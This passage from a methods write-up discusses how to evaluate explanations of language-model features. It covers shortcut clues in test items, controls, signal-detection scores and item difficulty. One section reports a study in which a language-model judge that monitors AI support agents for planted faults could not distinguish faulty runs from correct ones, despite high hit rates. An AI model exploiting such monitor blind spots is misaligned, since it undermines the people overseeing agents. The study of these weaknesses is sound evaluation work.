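Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages are short windows cut around the token where the feature is most active. In 91.3% of the positives, that token is exactly in the centre. The centre token is therefore nearly always marked in positives but rarely in negatives.

The centre rule's score of 0.979 partly depends on Chen having identified the right seed for the negatives. If the marks in the negatives were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880. That is still above the judges' average of 0.838, but the rule would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily happen by chance.

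Centred windows also affect simulation, even though it has no marks. A rule that predicts 1 for the centre token and 0 for all others gets an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. To see why this is so high, suppose 20 passages each have a single activation, always in the centre and of the same strength, and five passages have none. The rule predicts 25 activations, including all 20 real ones, and its correlation is 0.89. The correlation is lower for real features because their peaks vary in strength and other tokens are also active.

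A language model trained on such data can learn to predict the peak in the centre, but a model that has never seen such data has no basis for doing so. Chen trained a small judge with explanations on passages from 360 features and tested it on 100 other features, where it scored 0.526. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. When the judge trained with explanations predicted activations in ordinary windows, where the peak could be anywhere, its score fell to 0.193.

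Joining windows does not remove this clue. Chen joined stored windows into longer passages, four at a time, and a rule that predicted activation at the centre of each window still scored 0.496.

### The order of passages

The third clue is in the data that OpenAI released in 2023. Each neuron's file lists its five top-activating passages first. Chen tried a rule that uses only this order, predicting 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the rest. On 400 neurons its average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, and it beat GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it could not have used the clue, but a judge that reads all the passages in file order could. Shuffling them is an easy fix. (Judges may also prefer a certain position for reasons of their own,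 which a later section covers.)

Chen also scored a predictor that is given each passage's true mean activation and predicts that mean for every token in it. It scored 0.288, the highest score possible using only each passage's overall activation, with no information about which tokens are responsible. Judges aren't given these means, so they can't use this method as a shortcut. GPT-4's 0.160 is well below 0.288, so the score alone doesn't show that GPT-4 could identify the right tokens.

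### Splitting a simulation score

To find out whether a judge can identify the right tokens, Chen splits the simulation score into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first part comes from differences between tokens within a passage, and the second from differences between whole passages. To get r_w, the tester subtracts each passage's mean from its token activations, separately for the true and predicted values, and correlates what remains. r_b is the correlation, weighted by passage length, between the true and predicted passage means. η² is the share of variance in the true activations that comes from differences between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predicted activations.

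For example, if two passages of three tokens each have true activations of 0, 0, 9 and 0, 0, 0, then η² = 0.2.

| Predictions | Within passages | Between passages | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 9 and 0, 0, 0 (all correct) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0 (right passage, no particular token) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0, 9, 0 and 0, 0, 0 (right passage, wrong token) | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
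| 0, 0, 9 and 0, 0, 9 (last token of every passage) | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |

The second judge gets 0.45 just for recognising the right passage. This may be deserved, since an explanation that correctly describes the context in which a feature is active should help a judge recognise the passage. But the total score does not show which kind of knowledge the judge had. As the last row shows, a rule that always picks the last token does well on the within-passage part, so reporting that part separately deals with clues about passages but not with clues about positions.

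Chen used the split to compare GPT-4 with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. On the 400 neurons, Jev scored 0.197, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that difference came from between passages and only 0.010 from within them. Both models could identify tokens to some extent, with an r_w of 0.165 for Jev and 0.143 for GPT-4.

### Did the judges use the clues?

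A simple rule can beat the judges even if they weren't following it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took language inference items that a model could answer from part of the input and edited the rest so that the right answer changed. A model trained on the flawed data gave the new answer in roughly three-quarters of cases, whereas it would have kept its old answer if it had relied only on the unedited part.

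The stored fuzzing scores already suggest something similar. If the judges had only counted marks, they would have scored about 0.97, but they scored 0.84. Chen also compared positives that fitted a rule with positives from the same run that did not. Gemini accepted positives with an unmarked centre 24 percentage points less often than those with a marked centre. For Llama the gap was under four points, which could be chance. The passages also differed in other ways, so those with an off-centre peak may have been harder to judge. Neither model was less likely to accept positives that had the same number of marks as the negatives.

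The most direct test was to remove the clues and score the features again. Chen gave each negative the marks of a positive of the same length, leaving the text, explanation and order unchanged. The count rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499 and the centre rule's from 0.979 to 0.494. Llama 3.1 70B was rerun on both versions. It scored 0.861 on the original items, and its score changed by only −0.001 on the altered ones, with a confidence interval from −0.005 to 0.003. This is strong evidence that Llama's scores did not depend on the number or position of the marks.

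Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge that seemed more sensitive to the centre mark, was no longer available, so Gemma 3 27B replaced it. Gemma scored 0.028 higher without the clues. If it had been using them, its score would probably have dropped. However, a quarter of its replies were in the wrong format, so this result covers only 386 of the 500 features.

A clue could also change which features or SAEs score higher without changing average scores. Chen found no sign of this either. Removing the mark clues changed the score gap between a large and a small Gemma SAE by 0.004. For simulation, Chen compared Jev's scores for 49 features on the stored windows with its scores on ordinary text. The rank correlation was 0.73, higher than the 0.51 between Jev's scores on the stored windows and the centre rule's scores. Under a criterion fixed in advance, this did not count as evidence that the clue had reordered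 the features.

That result is weaker than the one for Llama, because nobody knows how large a reordering the test could detect. Chen tried to check this by planting a centre clue in some of the data. The clue raised Jev's scores but barely changed their order, so there was little reordering for the test to detect.

Jev scored higher on the stored windows (0.478) than on ordinary text (0.331). The stored windows had centred peaks, but they were also shorter. When Chen varied the two separately, using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the score by 0.084, while centring the peak lowered it by 0.006.

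### Building items without the clues

A tester can remove the position clue by cutting each window so that the peak falls at a random place. Chen did this with 64-token windows from web text, using five windows with an activation and five random ones for each feature. The centre rule scored 0.003 on these windows, and the best single position for all features scored only 0.015. Jev's score of 0.331 on the same windows therefore can't be due to a shared position clue.

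Plotting the positions of the peaks before scoring is worthwhile because in Chen's first attempt they clustered near the ends of the windows. The network's input should also include the beginning-of-text token if the SAE's training did. When Chen recomputed activations for the stored windows without this token, their median correlation with the published values was 0.08. Including the token raised the correlation to 0.98.

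The simplest remedy for fuzzing is to copy the marks of the positives onto the negatives, as Chen did for rescoring. If each set of marks is copied once, every rule based only on marks scores exactly 50%. Gururangan and colleagues likewise recommend balancing a clue across labels instead of deleting the items that contain it. They point out that removing every contradiction with the word "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels. Detection avoids the problem because its passages have no marks.

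Balanced marks don't remove clues in the text itself. These are a particular risk when the positives come from a corpus and a language model writes the negatives, because a judge may recognise the model's style. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that inference datasets written by language models can also be solved in part from the hypotheses alone. Having the same model write or paraphrase both kinds of example should reduce the difference in style, but the tester then needs to check the activations again.

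### Shuffled and blank explanations

A shuffled control gives the judge the same items with an explanation that belongs to another feature. On 50 of the Neuronpedia features, Jev's balanced accuracy in detection was 0.803 with the real explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones. *CoSy* (2024) used a similar check for image networks, comparing correct labels for 50 neurons with randomly chosen labels. The random labels consistently scored low.

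The control can also expose a faulty measure. *SAE-Audit* (2026) had a language model write passages to match each feature's name, then checked whether the feature was active on them. With passages written for a different feature's name, neurons and random directions still scored 36 to 66%, because they are active on almost any text. SAE features scored only 2 to 4%.

A low shuffled score shows that the judge uses the explanation, but the items may still contain clues. A sensible judge given the explanation "words for vehicles" and passages about soup rejects everything and scores 50%, even if the number of marks would have revealed every answer.

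A blank control is better at finding such clues. The tester leaves out the explanation and asks the judge to guess which items are positives. But a judge may fail to use a clue it hasn't had a chance to learn. In the multiple-choice study, the model that scored 41% on MMLU-Pro after training on the choices alone had scored only 23% when prompted with them before training. Likewise, Chen's small judge, trained with explanations, kept just 12% of its score when given blank ones, while the version trained without explanations reached 83%. If a judge has been trained on similar items, the tester should therefore train a second copy without explanations and compare the two.

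### Reporting the best explanation-free rule

Chen recommends publishing the score of the best explanation-free rule beside every judge's score. A judge's score then counts as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the rule's score and drops to that level or lower when the explanations are shuffled. The tester should choose the rules before seeing the results, since the best of many rules will look good partly by luck. On Chen's random windows, for instance, choosing the best position separately for each feature gave a correlation of 0.171, even though no position was useful in general. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 on these windows and only 0.019 with shuffled explanations, but its lead over this rule, which was designed to benefit from luck, was too small to be reliable.

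The stored fuzzing scores fail by this standard, although Llama's results hardly changed when Chen removed the clues. A judge that scores below the rule may still be reading the explanation carefully, but the tester can't tell from the original score and has to rebuild the items.

A test can be flawed even if the best explanation-free rule scores low on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, took SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model got wrong and gave the model the last noun of the premise as well. It then solved 15% of them, although the word was usually useless to a person. A discrimination test could have a similar clue that appears only when the explanation and passage are together. If an explainer copies a distinctive name from its examples, and the test's positive passages come from the same articles, a judge can match the name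 without understanding the feature. No explanation-free rule would detect this, which is another reason to take the explainer's examples and the test passages from different articles.

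## Accuracy, d-prime and response bias

Even when a test contains no clues, the tester still has to turn the answers into a score. Suppose two judges read the same explanation and answer the same yes-or-no items. A neutral judge says yes to 84% of the positives and 16% of the negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 84%. A lenient judge says yes to 98% of the positives and 50% of the negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 74%. According to signal detection theory, which psychophysicists adopted from radar research in the 1950s, the two judges can tell positives from negatives about equally well, and the lenient judge scores lower because it says yes more readily.

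### Evidence and the criterion

The theory assumes that each passage gives the judge some amount of evidence that the feature activates on it. The amount varies because some positives fit the explanation only loosely and some negatives fit it by coincidence. In the simplest version, the evidence from negatives follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evidence from positives follows a curve of the same shape, with a mean higher by an amount called d-prime, or d′. The judge says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold k, called the criterion.

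The hit rate H is then the share of the positive curve above k, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the negative curve above k:

H = Φ(d′ − k)

F = Φ(−k)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Its inverse, z, converts a share back into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both equations and subtracting one from the other removes k:

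d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Adding them instead shows how far the criterion is from the midpoint between the two curves:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A judge with no response bias has a c of 0. A negative c means the judge leans towards yes, and a positive c towards no.

| Judge | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0 | 0.84 |
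| Lenient | 98% | 50% | 2.05 | 0 | 2.05 | −1.03 | 0.74 |

If the lenient judge moved its criterion to the midpoint, its balanced accuracy would rise to about 85%, although it would be no better at telling the passages apart.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether this theory describes language models. Six open base models and versions of them post-trained to act as assistants classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. If the theory holds, changing a judge's expectations should move its criterion but not its d′. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Changing the stated percentage moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, and the prediction held approximately.

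In 23 of 36 conditions, the bias was so strong that a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Its one-word answers therefore carried little information, so Laubrock calculated d′ from how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other, which still varied from text to text. On newspaper articles, the post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01, meaning that it leaned more towards "AI" for the human texts than for the AI texts. Response bias can't cause a negative d′, because it shifts the preference by the same amount for every text.

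Instructions are a less reliable way to move the criterion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two models with a prompt that encouraged conservative answers to trivia questions. The models refused to answer 8 to 11% of the questions and became less sensitive, while the criterion barely moved. If testers can read the judge's probability of answering yes, they can avoid this problem by recording the probabilities once and trying different thresholds afterwards.

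### A hit rate without discrimination

A study of judges that check the work of AI agents shows the danger of reporting only hit rates. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk where an agent looks up orders and issues refunds. A program produced correct runs and then made copies with one fault each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. A 14-billion-parameter language model read the customer's request and the agent's final reply, then decided whether something had gone wrong.

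Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge read the same text as it did for the correct run and could not detect the fault. Its hit rates on these four types still ranged from 34% to 76%. It flagged each faulty run exactly when it flagged the corresponding correct run, so the difference between its hit rate and its false-alarm rate was zero. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the model, the hit rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and the difference was still zero.

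The hit rates differed because the judge flagged some situations more readily than others. Among correct runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds but none of 50 cases in which the agent had passed the customer to a person for certain other reasons. Faults that occurred only in refunds therefore had the highest hit rates.

Using d′ alone would not have prevented the mistake. The judge flagged 33% of all correct runs. Comparing that rate with the 76% hit rate gives a d′ of 1.15, which looks like moderate sensitivity. The comparison is misleading because the correct runs include many situations in which the judge rarely flags anything. Only a comparison of each faulty run with its own correct version shows that d′ is really zero.

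The same thing could happen in a test of explanations if the positives are mostly recipes, the negatives are mostly news, and the judge says yes more often to recipes regardless of the explanation. Minimal pairs prevent this, since both texts have the same subject. Shuffled explanations can reveal it if the tester compares how often the judge says yes to positives and to negatives.

An F1 score can also hide a complete lack of discrimination. In the same study, a smaller judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones, and its F1 was 0.852. Flagging every run would have scored 0.857, because 300 of the runs contained faults.

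### From yes-or-no answers to forced choice

Signal detection theory also predicts how a judge will do in a different format. In a two-alternative choice, the judge compares the evidence from a positive with the evidence from a negative and picks the passage with more. The difference between the two has a mean of d′. If they are independent, their variances add up to 2, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The judge is right when the difference is above zero, and the probability of this is

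P₂ = Φ(d′/√2)

This probability is also the AUC, which is based on the same comparison between a random positive and a random negative. A tester can therefore estimate two-alternative accuracy from ratings of single passages by comparing each positive's rating with each negative's. Solving the formula for d′ gives d′ = √2 z(AUC), which is how Laubrock calculated it.

With m alternatives, the positive must have more evidence than all m − 1 negatives. If the positive's evidence is x, each negative has less with probability Φ(x), so all of them do with probability Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

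Pₘ = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and the integral runs from minus infinity to infinity. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, computed the values of d′ for up to 1,000 alternatives. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, added an approximation that needs no integral. They replace Pₘ with Φ((d′ − μ)/σ), where μ and σ depend on m. For 100 alternatives, μ is 2.50 and σ is 1.09, and the result is within a quarter of a percentage point of the exact one.

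| Format | Chance | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, without response bias | 50% | 69% | 84% | 93% |
| 2 alternatives | 50% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 alternatives | 25% | 55% | 82% | 96% |
| 10 alternatives | 10% | 34% | 67% | 90% |
| 100 alternatives | 1% | 8% | 32% | 68% |

The first two rows have the same chance level but different accuracies. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 2 gets 84% of yes-or-no detection items right and 92% of forced-choice pairs, because in a pair the judge has evidence from two passages. Under these assumptions, the two scores reflect the same sensitivity.

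The formula also explains why accuracy in the medical study was higher than independent comparisons would predict. For DINOv3, the right description beat a given wrong one 93.5% of the time on average. If the four comparisons were independent, it would have come first among five in 76% of cases, but it did so in 83%. The comparisons aren't independent because all four involve the same right description, so if the evidence for it is weak, it may lose to several others at once. As an AUC, 93.5% corresponds to a d′ of 2.14, which predicts 82% with five alternatives. For BiomedParse, the same calculation predicts 70%, which matches the observed figure, while independence would have predicted 60%.

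With 1,000 descriptions to choose from, the formula predicts that the right one would come first about 15% of the time for DINOv3 and 7% for BiomedParse. These predictions are much less certain because they depend on the far end of the curve for wrong descriptions, and a test with five alternatives reveals very little about that part of the curve.

### Bias in a forced choice

A forced choice removes the tendency to say yes, but a judge may still prefer one position. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time when the positive comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. Its overall accuracy is 77.5%, which converts to a d′ of 1.07. This understates the judge's sensitivity, because some of its errors come from preferring the first position.

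*Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) gives a formula that separates the two. It treats "first" as the yes answer and divides by √2 because there are two passages:

d′ = [z(H) − z(F)] / √2

The judge answers "first" in 95% of the items where that answer is right and in 40% of the items where it is wrong, so its d′ is 1.34. Without its preference for the first position, the judge would have been right 83% of the time. Formats with more alternatives have the same problem, and *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) extends signal detection theory to handle it.

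### Odd-one-out needs its own conversion

An odd-one-out item with five examples has the same 20% chance level as a five-way forced choice. But the forced-choice formula for d-prime assumes that the judge knows what to look for and picks the example with the most evidence of it. In an odd-one-out test without an explanation, the judge must work out what the examples have in common. The odd one could have more of some property than the rest or less of it, so the judge looks for the example furthest from the others in either direction.

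This makes the task much harder. With three examples, the judge might find the two that are closest together and pick the third.

| Format | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the positive from three | 63% | 87% | 97% |
| Pick the odd one out of three | 42% | 60% | 78% |

A tester who applied the forced-choice formula to an odd-one-out score of 60% would get a d′ of 0.89 instead of 2. Psychophysicists have published separate tables for odd-one-out tests with up to 32 examples.

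Even the right table may not suit the intruder tests in interpretability. It is based on the assumption that examples differ along a single scale, whereas passages can differ in subject, wording, style and more at once. The tests by Paulo and Belrose and by Jedryszek and Crook also marked tokens in each example, which gave judges a hint about what to compare. For these tests, reporting plain accuracy next to the chance level is safer, as both studies did.

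### Rates of 0 and 1

A judge that accepts every positive has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. This happens often in tests of explanations, because a good explanation can easily produce 20 hits out of 20.

The usual solution is the log-linear correction. The tester adds half a hit and half a miss to the positives, and half a false alarm and half a correct rejection to the negatives:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (positives + 1)

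F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (negatives + 1)

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) used simulations to compare the log-linear correction with another common rule, which changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items. The log-linear correction was less biased and always underestimated d′, while the other rule could err in either direction.

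The log-linear correction should apply to every judge, not only to those with a rate of 0 or 1. Recent studies differ on this. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026), which measures how well language models find defects planted in documents, adds 0.5 to every count. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures whether people can recognise AI teammates, applies the correction only when a rate is 0 or 1.

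Under either policy, the d′ of a perfect judge depends on the number of items. It is 3.96 with 20 positives and 20 negatives, and 5.16 with 100 of each. With 20 positives and five negatives, the typical numbers in Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, it is 3.36. In that case the correction gives the judge a c of −0.30, a bias towards yes that comes entirely from having unequal numbers of positives and negatives.

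The limit also applies when d′ is calculated from an AUC. Laubrock caps the AUC just below 1, so the highest possible d′ is 3.64 with 100 pairs of texts and 4.54 with 748. This makes differences between very good explanations hard to interpret, and the standard error of d′, covered in a later section, adds to the difficulty.

Pooling items from many features makes extreme rates less common, but it can lower d′ when the judge's criterion differs between features. Suppose the judge has 98% hits and 50% false alarms on one feature, and 50% hits and 2% false alarms on another. Its d′ is 2.05 on both. If the tester pools equal numbers of items from the two features, the rates become 74% and 26%, and d′ drops to 1.29.

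### When the curves have different shapes

So far, the curves for positives and negatives have had the same width. In a test of explanations, the evidence may well vary more for positives than for negatives, because positives range from strong, typical activations to weak ones that barely fit the explanation. The value of d′ then depends on the criterion. For example, suppose the evidence for positives has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the evidence for negatives still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

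| Criterion k | H | F | z(H) − z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 50% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 75% | 16% | 1.67 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 2.00 |

The same judge appears more sensitive as it becomes more cautious. To correct for this, the tester needs results at several criteria, for example from a judge that rates its confidence. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line if both curves are normal, and its slope s is the standard deviation for negatives divided by that for positives. A measure that allows for different widths is

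dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s z(F)]

In the example, s is 0.67 and dₐ is 1.57 at every criterion.

Cacioli tested how well the probabilities that three language models assigned to their trivia answers separated right answers from wrong ones. The slopes were well below 1, ranging from 0.52 to 0.84 across the main conditions, compared with about 0.8 in studies of human memory. Judging passages against an explanation is a different task, so its slopes may differ, but it isn't safe to assume equal widths.

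The results also suggest that the curves were not normal. If they were, dₐ would equal √2 z(AUC), even if their widths differed. The table compares √2 z(AUC) with the dₐ that Cacioli reports.

| Model | AUC | √2 z(AUC) | Reported dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base model | 0.836 | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.773 | 1.06 | 1.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.713 | 0.80 | 1.97 |

The figures nearly agree for the base model but differ greatly for Mistral, which is the most sensitive of the three models by dₐ but the least by AUC. Part of the difference comes from how the study grouped the probabilities into bins, since another method lowers Mistral's dₐ to between 1.45 and 1.59. The calculation may also contain an error, because the printed formula multiplies z(H), rather than z(F), by s, which would be right only if s were the inverse ratio. The conclusion that Mistral was better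 than Llama 3 Instruct at telling right answers from wrong ones depends on the fitted curves, and the AUC contradicts it.

AUC is safer here because it uses only the order of the ratings. Replacing each probability with its logarithm, or with any other number that preserves the order, leaves AUC unchanged. It is therefore not a problem if a judge's probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1, as long as the small differences between them are meaningful.

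A judge that applies an explanation as a strict rule is a more serious exception. Every passage either fits or doesn't, so there are only two levels of evidence and no curve. If 84% of positives and 16% of negatives fit, the judge's balanced accuracy is 84%. Its accuracy in a two-alternative choice is the same, as in the earlier example of a broad and a narrow explanation, whereas the normal model predicts 92%. Occasional random answers, covered in the next section, also violate the model's assumptions.

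### Which question each score answers

The table gives four scores for the two judges from the start of the section and for a strategy of always answering yes. The scores assume equal numbers of positives and negatives, and the AUCs also assume normal curves of equal width.

| Score | Question it answers | Neutral judge | Lenient judge | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | How often are the judge's answers right, if positives and negatives count equally? | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
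| F1 | How complete and how clean is the set of passages that the judge accepts? | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| AUC | How often does a positive get a higher rating than a negative? | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| d′ | How many standard deviations separate the evidence for positives and negatives? | 1.99 | 2.05 | 0 |

F1 is the only one of these scores that depends on the proportion of positives in the test. Always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the items are positives, 0.86 when three-quarters are, and 0.18 when one in ten is. An F1 score is therefore meaningful only if the test has the same proportion of positives as the text where people will use the explanation, or if the tester reweights the results to match.

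Comparing AUC with balanced accuracy can show whether a judge's threshold is badly placed. For the judge Jev, Chen reports a balanced accuracy of 0.803 in detection and 0.797 in fuzzing on the same 50 features. Chen's table also has a second score, apparently the AUC, which is 0.893 for detection and 0.949 for fuzzing. With normal curves of equal width, those AUCs would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.81 in detection and 0.88 in fuzzing. So Jev's threshold was about right for detection, but in fuzzing it probably cost around eight points. (The fuzzing items still contained the clues from the marks, so the higher AUC doesn't mean that the explanations were better at identifying tokens.)

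The comparison works only if the judge gives graded ratings. Van der Ben and colleagues define their detection and fuzzing scores as the AUC of a binary classifier. If the judge answers only yes or no, that AUC is ½(1 + H − F), which equals balanced accuracy.

Studies of feature explanations don't seem to use d′. Chen reports balanced accuracy, Zimmermann and colleagues report the share of correct choices, and McCann describes the proposed discrimination score as a version of pairwise AUC. The measure is more common in nearby fields. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses d′ and c to compare the decisions of 290 people who looked for themes in texts, either unaided or with different kinds of AI help. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies signal detection theory to explanations of product recommendations, but uses A′, a measure of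 sensitivity that doesn't require normal curves.

### A lenient judge or a broad explanation

The best reason to use d′ is to compare results from different judges. If one team used the neutral judge and another the lenient one, the same explanations would score ten points lower on balanced accuracy with the second team, but d′ would be almost the same. A reader who saw only the accuracies might conclude that the second team's features were harder to explain, when its judge just said yes more often.

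When the same judge tests different explanations, d′ can hide the mistake that the test should find. Suppose the judge has 84% hits and 16% false alarms with one explanation, and 98% and 50% with another. The second explanation is probably too broad, since it fits nearly all the positives but also half of the negatives. Its d′ is slightly higher, because the formula treats the extra yes answers as response bias. Someone who used it to predict when the feature activates would be wrong on half of the passages where the feature is inactive. Balanced accuracy penalises these false alarms, and it doesn't depend on any theory about the judge's evidence.

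Accuracy also fits the intended use more directly than d′ does. Suppose a feature activates on one passage in 10,000, and someone wants to find those passages with at least 50% precision. With a d′ of 2 and normal curves of equal width, the judge would need a criterion so strict that it would miss more than 999 of every 1,000 positives. This suggests that a d′ of 2 is low for this purpose. But the calculation relies on the extreme end of the curve, where the assumption of normality is least trustworthy, so counting false alarms on thousands of ordinary passages is better evidence.

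A tester can correct for a judge's general leniency while still penalizing broad explanations. The tester records graded ratings and uses a separate set of features to choose one threshold for each judge, so that the judge's average hit rate equals its average rate of correct rejections. The tester then applies that threshold to every other feature. A lenient judge gets a stricter threshold, but an explanation that attracts more false alarms than the others still loses accuracy.

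The published results should include the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, and the number of positives and negatives for each feature, so that readers can calculate balanced accuracy, F1, d′ and c. Readers can't calculate an AUC from these without assuming a shape for the curves, so the ratings for individual items are worth publishing too.

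## Setting the difficulty

Two explanations can get different scores only if the judge does better with one of them. On very easy items, the judge is right with almost any explanation, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. On very hard items, the judge guesses no matter what the explanation says, which is a floor effect.

### Ties at the top and the bottom

Suppose a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", except in song lyrics. One explanation correctly names the two words, and the other refers to any negative word. Neither mentions lyrics. The table gives invented balanced accuracies for four kinds of negative example.

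| Negatives | "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | "'stop' after a negative word" |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 98% | 98% |
| Other uses of "stop", such as "bus stop" | 97% | 96% |
| "Stop" after other negative words, such as "never stop" | 90% | 55% |
| "Won't stop" in song lyrics | 50% | 50% |

Only the negatives like "never stop" show clearly which explanation is better. If the test had equal numbers of all four kinds of item, the averages would be 84% and 75%. The very easy and impossible items would shrink a 35-point difference to nine points.

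Harder negatives do not always separate explanations better. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores for random negatives and for passages that activate a similar feature. It compares standard SAEs with a "bypass" version, trained after removing the direction that accounts for most of the variation in a model's activations. The table shows AUCs for the 100 features in each SAE whose removal harmed the model most. Mistral Small 24B wrote the explanations and Qwen2.5 32B judged them.

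| Model | Random negatives: standard | Random negatives: bypass | Similar features: standard | Similar features: bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.665 | 0.715 | 0.629 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.669 | 0.743 | 0.554 | 0.631 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.586 | 0.699 | 0.625 | 0.621 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.831 | 0.733 | 0.779 | 0.581 |

The harder negatives eliminated the bypass version's lead on GPT-2 and Qwen, barely changed it on Pythia, and doubled the standard version's lead on Llama. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the paper gives confidence intervals only for random negatives. When the two language models swapped roles, the bypass version kept its lead on GPT-2 and Qwen.

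For randomly chosen features, the harder negatives mostly brought scores closer together. When Qwen wrote the explanations, the standard SAEs' AUCs for eight models ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 with random negatives and from 0.64 to 0.71 with the harder ones. Scores have less room to differ as they approach 0.5.

### The psychometric function

Psychophysicists describe how accuracy depends on difficulty with a curve called the psychometric function. In a hearing test, the horizontal axis might be the loudness of a tone. In a test of explanations, it could be the similarity x between negatives and positives, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy then falls as x rises:

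ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + e^(β(x − α)))

The curve has four parameters:

- γ is the guessing rate, the accuracy on items that are too hard for the judge.
- λ is the lapse rate, the share of errors that remain even on the easiest items.
- α is the threshold, the similarity at which accuracy is halfway between its highest and lowest levels.
- β is the slope, which determines how quickly accuracy falls around the threshold.

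The table compares two explanations whose curves differ only in their thresholds. Both curves have a guessing rate of 50%, a lapse rate of 2% and a slope of 10.

| Similarity of negatives | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.75 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.1% | 97.8% | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 92.3% | 96.6% | 4.3 |
| 0.6 | 74.0% | 89.2% | 15.2 |
| 0.7 | 62.9% | 79.9% | 17.0 |
| 0.8 | 55.7% | 68.1% | 12.4 |
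| 1.0 | 50.9% | 53.6% | 2.8 |

The best items for comparing the two explanations have a similarity of about 0.7, which is between the two thresholds. At a similarity of 0.2, the explanations are almost tied.

The guessing rate is 1/m for a choice among m alternatives only if the items contain no clues. In the image tests described earlier, people reached 60% on ResNet-50 with references that revealed little about the unit, so a curve for that test should level off near 60% instead of 50%.

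Lapses are errors unrelated to difficulty. A person may press the wrong key, and a language model may lose count of the passages in a batch or reply in the wrong format. Lapses lower the scores of the best explanations most. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 5 gets 99.4% of yes-or-no items right. If it answers 4% of items at random, its accuracy drops to 97.4% and its measured d′ to 3.9. The same lapse rate lowers a d′ of 1 only to 0.96.

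Fitting a curve without a lapse rate can also distort the threshold. If λ were zero in the example, the first explanation would have an error rate of only about 0.1% at a similarity of 0. One careless mistake there would be so improbable under that curve that the best-fitting curve would become much flatter. Allowing for a lapse rate of 1 or 2% avoids this.

### Other ways to vary the difficulty

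The horizontal axis can also be the activation strength of the positive examples. Weak activations are usually harder to recognise, as in the intruder tests, where accuracy fell in the lower deciles.

A tester can also vary the number of alternatives. The guessing rate then changes along the axis, since it is 1/m for m alternatives, but the tester can still look for the number at which accuracy falls to 50%. Under the equal-width normal model from the previous section, that number is about five for a d′ of 1, about 30 for a d′ of 2 and roughly 450 for a d′ of 3. Adding random alternatives is easy, but it mostly tests whether a judge can avoid many unlikely mistakes. Using similar negatives shows more directly which detail an explanation lacks.

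### Less extreme photographs

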